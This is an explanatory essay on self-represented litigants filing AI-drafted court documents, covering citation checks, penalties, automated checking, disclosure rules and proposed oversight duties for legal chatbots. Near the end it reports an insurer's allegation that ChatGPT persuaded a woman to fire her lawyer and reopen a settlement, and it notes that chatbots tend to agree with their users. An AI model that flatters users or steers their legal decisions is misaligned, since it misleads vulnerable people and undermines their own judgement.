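Courts in several countries have accepted that people without a lawyer are responsible for the AI output they use. An English judge considered false citations as problematic from a litigant in person as from a lawyer, although the penalties may differ, according to Solicitor News. British Columbia's Court of Appeal held in *Wu v. Murray* that the person using the tool remains responsible, as Mondaq reports. In an Israeli case in Charlotin's database, a man without a lawyer told the court that he had used AI and asked the judge to treat any error as an honest mistake. The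 judge refused, because everyone who addresses the court has to check that the precedents they cite exist, and ordered him to pay 500 shekels.

The objection to requiring self-represented litigants to check AI output is that they usually lack lawyers' databases and training, and a duty is unfair to people who lack the means to fulfil it. The strength of this objection depends on what they have to check. The Provincial Court of BC's *Guidance on using AI to prepare for court* (2026) tells both lawyers and litigants to make sure that AI material is "authentic, accurate and reliable", and some of the checks this involves are much harder than others.

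| What has to be right | How Ray could check it | What might stop him |
|---|---|---|
| Length and format | Compare the draft with the court's rules | He doesn't know there is a limit |
| Facts | Compare them with his own records | He prefers the chatbot's version |
| Each case exists | Search for it on a free website | The website doesn't have every real case |
| Each quotation is real | Open the decision and search for the words | He can't get the full text |
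| Each case supports his argument | Read the decision | He lacks legal training |
| The argument is relevant | Compare it with what he has to prove | He lacks legal training |

A case from Israel shows the difference between the fourth and fifth rows. Self-represented plaintiffs appeared to quote one of the judge's own earlier judgments. She looked it up and found that it didn't contain the quotation or deal with the legal question. Anyone with the text could have found in a minute that the quotation was missing, but the plaintiffs would have had to read and understand the judgment to see that it was about something else.

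Statutes can be easier to check than cases because many governments publish them for free. Exall describes a November 2026 ruling on a document in which AI had added words to legislation. A litigant could have caught this by comparing the document with the published legislation, without knowing what the law meant.

Free access to case law would help with the middle rows, even if the collection is incomplete. Suppose Ray's draft cites 20 decisions, two of them invented, and a free website has 90% of all real decisions. He would find about 16 of the 18 real cases and neither of the invented ones. He can't tell which of the four missing cases are real, but if he deletes all four, he loses only two real cases and files no invented ones. It is therefore fair to require people without a lawyer to cite only decisions they have opened, as long as the court doesn't hold the shorter list against them.

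Better access to legal databases won't help people who don't use them to check AI output. Lawyers account for 587 of the US entries, and some of them used AI products from the companies that run the commercial databases. Pfefferkorn found that 90% of the firms in her sample were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. She points to heavy caseloads and a lack of support, which suggests that time matters as well as training.

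It seems reasonable to expect everyone to check that a case exists and contains the quoted words. Penalising Ray for misunderstanding a real decision is much less reasonable, since people without lawyers misunderstood decisions long before chatbots existed.

### Warnings, fines and lost cases

Most courts deal with the unfairness by adjusting the penalty. In a 2025 US tax case, for example, a man cited nonexistent cases. Because he had no lawyer, the judge chose not to punish him but warned him about doing it again. Another court struck out a litigant's document and let him file a new one.

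Some Canadian judges and tribunals ignore the nonexistent cases a litigant cites and decide the rest of the dispute, according to Sookman (2026). British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that handles small claims and similar disputes, did this even though its rules prohibit parties from citing nonexistent cases or laws. The litigant loses only an argument that had no support. But if a tribunal never does more than this, litigants have little reason to check their citations, and the other side still has to search for the cases.

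Fines are fairly rare for people without lawyers. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* counted at least 24 in the United States by early March 2026. Charlotin's database had 160 US entries for self-represented litigants in October 2025 and 885 a year later, so 24 fines would be between 3% and 15% of the entries at the time. By Vaquill's October count, 27% of the entries for US lawyers had a dollar amount attached, though some of those amounts were the other side's legal fees, not fines. The median amount was $3,000.

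A litigant can also lose all or part of the case. In 2025 a federal court in Mississippi dismissed a woman's federal claims against a police officer, partly to penalize her for citing invented cases as key authorities. It let other claims continue because a child's interests were at stake. In August 2026 Nova Scotia's Court of Appeal dismissed a father's appeal about parenting time and child support. *Nova Scotia court tosses out self-represented litigant's appeal after he blames AI* (Mach, 2026) reports that the father had submitted AI-generated transcripts and lied about who prepared them. The judge wrote that the case was "not about a rogue AI tool".

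Dishonesty and persistence are good reasons for a heavier penalty, because they don't depend on legal training. An English court ordered a litigant in person to pay £24,727 in costs after his opponent could not find at least 27 of the cases he cited. The litigant, a former solicitor, did not withdraw or correct the citations after learning they were false.

Robert Buckland, a former lord chancellor, wants English judges to use costs orders more often against "AI slop" litigation. He argues that AI has changed the "economics of litigation" (So, 2026, *UK judges urged to apply costs regime to limit AI slop litigation*). There is a good case for his proposal, because a chatbot can produce a hundred pages for almost nothing, while the other side may have to pay a lawyer to answer them. A costs order shifts some of that expense to the person who caused it.

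However, a penalty deters only people who know they are at risk, and many litigants still don't know that AI can invent a case. It would be fairer to give people a specific warning and a chance to correct the document, and to reserve costs orders for those who ignore the warning or lie. This won't always work. A Queensland tribunal warned a litigant to check her authorities, but she then cited four invented cases, and the tribunal responded with another warning.

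Costs orders can also favour litigants who use AI well. Exall reports that in November 2026 an English judge let successful litigants in person recover the price of an AI subscription from the other side, because they had bought it specifically for the case and the amount was reasonable.

### Checking citations when a document arrives

A court could run every new document through software that looks up the citations. Such tools exist, and Charlotin has built one. An automatic check would apply to everyone equally and find invented cases before the other side wasted time on them.

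The difficulty is false alarms. Suppose a court receives 10,000 citations, of which 200 are invented. The software flags 95% of the invented ones, or 190. It also flags 3% of the 9,800 real ones, or 294, because it can't find them, perhaps due to a typing error or a gap in its collection. Only 39% of the 484 flagged citations are invented.

A court therefore shouldn't automatically reject a document because software flagged it. If Dana filed her answer on the tenth court day and the software rejected it over a misprint, she could face a default judgment even though her answer was otherwise fine. The court could accept the answer, send her a list of the cases it couldn't find, and give her a few days to correct or delete them. A clerk could send this list without giving legal advice, since writing "We could not find this case" doesn't tell her what to argue.

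The software would be even more useful inside the chatbot or form that produces the draft, because the user could fix the problem before anyone else saw it. Wherever it runs, it would not flag a real case that doesn't support the argument. It also would not have flagged the 300-page skeleton argument if the citations were real, although a page-count check would have.

### Telling the court about AI

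Some courts have considered making people disclose their use of AI. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered requiring lawyers and self-represented litigants to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its text for accuracy, according to eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026). The court did not adopt the rule.

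Ray could have signed that certificate honestly after reading his draft and finding it convincing. A more specific statement, such as "I have opened and read every case cited here", would be harder to sign without reading the cases. It would also tell people who had never heard of hallucinations what to look for.

Disclosure alone gives a judge little information once most people use AI. In Santa Clara County, 72% of self-represented plaintiffs' complaints now show signs of AI use, so a box marked "I used AI" would hardly help a judge pick out the doubtful ones. Judges might also become more suspicious of papers from litigants who honestly tick the box than of papers from those who leave it empty.

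The reasons for disclosure are stronger for evidence. A witness statement is supposed to contain the witness's own account, so a judge needs to know if a chatbot supplied the words, even when every fact is right. Exall describes an English ruling from April 2026 in which the judge was concerned about this. In a Scottish case he covered in September, AI had helped people make the right allegations in their claim, but they had little evidence for those allegations.

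England has not settled its rules. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, covers statements of case, skeleton arguments, witness statements and expert reports separately in its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026). This is sensible, because a rule that suits a witness statement could be pointless for a legal argument. Ireland's High Court had already issued a practice direction on generative AI in court documents by the end of July 2026.

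### Colorado's list of duties for toolmakers

All these rules apply after a tool has produced its output. A Colorado subcommittee has considered what developers should do beforehand. The Legal Technology Advisory Committee's *Outline of Issues* (2026), dated 16 February and posted by the state's courts in March, is a nonbinding discussion document, but it is unusually detailed about human oversight of AI for self-represented litigants.

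The subcommittee suggests ranking its principles, with justice first. At least one contributor wants to define justice as closing the gap in access to justice. Integrity is second, followed by informed agency (people making their own decisions with a proper understanding), substantive equality, transparency, privacy and fairness. Respect and people's real ability to use the tools come last.

The outline ranks privacy sixth but treats it as close to an absolute limit in dangerous situations, because a leak in an immigration or domestic violence case could lead to deportation or physical harm. A designer would therefore be wrong to always put the higher-ranked principle first. The subcommittee also expects to revisit the order as technology and the law change.

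The outline then lists nine harms. Familiar ones include invented cases, false confidence, overreliance and the disclosure of private facts. Others are bias against vulnerable groups, failures that users can't see, and advice that follows the correct procedure but is bad strategy. The subcommittee also worries that confident recommendations may replace a person's own judgement while seeming to strengthen it. The last harm is that the people least able to notice a mistake are probably also the least able to fix it.

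The outline's claim that a wrong filing can leave litigants worse off than filing nothing is too general. It may be true for Ray, who could lose a good claim by suing on a bad one. But if Dana files nothing, the landlord can get a default judgment, so even a clumsy answer is usually better for her than none.

The subcommittee's most useful demand is that each principle lead to specific, auditable design requirements. The outline doesn't match each principle to its requirements, but its recommendations include suitable candidates. The last column gives examples of tests an auditor might run.

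| Principle | Requirement from the outline | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | Raise defences that users may not know to ask about | Describe Dana's eviction without the heating and see if the tool asks about repairs |
| Integrity | Legal content expires unless someone reviews it | Look for the old five-day packet |
| Informed agency | Explain options without steering the user towards one | Ask about a settlement offer and have lawyers assess the reply |
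| Equality | Measure performance separately for different groups | Ask the same questions in English and Spanish and compare the errors |
| Transparency | Give warnings that fit the task | Ask about a deadline and see what appears next to the date |
| Privacy | Keep no identifying information after the session without consent | Search the stored records for a test user's name |

The subcommittee wants lawyers to review a "statistically meaningful" sample of answers, with more from eviction, wage garnishment and protective order cases. An auditor would still need numbers, because 16 answers and 299 answers could both fit that description, though a perfect score on 16 is much weaker evidence. A toolmaker could clearly pass or fail a requirement such as "review 299 random eviction answers every quarter."

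The recommendations for human review go further than those of any service in Alaska, British Columbia or Nevada. Users could ask for a human to review any answer without giving a reason. A named lawyer or oversight officer could stop a feature that failed its checks. Independent reviewers would audit major updates before release, and the organisation would try to link the tool's answers to later court outcomes. If an error could have caused serious harm, the organisation would have to find and tell the affected users, which would have helped Leo when the chatbot was wrong about his car.

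Some of these requirements conflict. To warn Leo, the organisation needs a permanent record of what it told him and a way to reach him, but it is also supposed to delete identifying information after the session unless he agrees otherwise. Asking for consent would only partly solve this, because people who refused would get no warning. The outline also criticises boilerplate warnings at the start of a session but later recommends prominent notices at the same point.

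Tracking outcomes can also conflict with letting litigants make informed decisions. For example, a litigant might choose to fight if she understood her options. A tool that steered her towards settlement might get better results on average, and so score well in an audit that counts only wins and losses, but it would take the decision away from her.

The biggest practical problem is that these duties may not reach the tools people use. A court or legal aid group can build a chatbot that meets all of them, but the subcommittee expects people to use ChatGPT instead if the approved tool has long forms or a confusing menu. Heavy duties on careful toolmakers could therefore leave more people using tools from less careful ones. The outline proposes making approved tools free and easy to use, putting them on court websites and eviction notices, and exploring ways to make "platforms, not users" liable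 when general chatbots cause harm.

### Banning legal advice, and suing over it

New York legislators were considering a stronger measure in March 2026, Bloomberg Government reported. The bill would ban generative AI tools from giving legal advice and let people sue the owners of chatbots that gave it.

A ban would put the duty on the companies that can change the software, instead of leaving all the checking to the user. But it would apply to good advice as well as bad. A chatbot that told Dana to mention her heating would be giving legal advice in the usual sense, and that advice could save her home. A company afraid of lawsuits might well block such questions, which would mainly hurt people who have no lawyer to ask. Liability for wrong advice that causes harm would be a better-targeted rule, although courts would have to decide how much care a chatbot's owner owes to someone who typed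 in only half the facts.

One lawsuit is already testing whether existing law on unlicensed legal practice applies to AI companies. In early March 2026 an insurer, apparently Nippon Life, sued OpenAI for practising law without a licence. The insurer alleges that ChatGPT convinced a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a disability settlement.

The plaintiff in that case is the insurer, not the woman who followed the advice. If it wins, companies that face AI-assisted litigants might be able to recover their costs from the chatbot's maker, which would be fairer than taking the money from someone on disability benefits. But a win wouldn't by itself compensate litigants who lost a good settlement. The insurer may also find it difficult to prove that the chatbot caused its losses, because the woman may have wanted to reopen her case before she asked the chatbot. Since chatbots tend to agree with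 their users, the transcript could support either side.

Pfefferkorn asks less of the companies, arguing that those selling legal research tools to lawyers shouldn't exaggerate what the tools can do or hide their faults. The Federal Trade Commission's order against DoNotPay imposes a similar requirement on that company's advertising.

### Why the EU's oversight rule misses most litigants

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it, and they should be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

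The Act's high-risk list includes AI meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to particular facts, as well as AI for similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. A chatbot that helps Dana write her answer isn't on the list, because it assists a party rather than the court. A court's public information service, like AVA, probably isn't either. The Los Angeles tool for checking default judgments probably would be if a European court used it, because its recommendations help staff and judges decide whether the law's requirements are met.

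The Act requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI where this isn't obvious, which should stop them from posing as human lawyers, but it doesn't require anyone to check their legal answers. The oversight rule could apply if a European small-claims judge used AI to analyse the evidence in Mei's dispute with her contractor. But if Mei used the same model to prepare her case, she would have to check its output herself.
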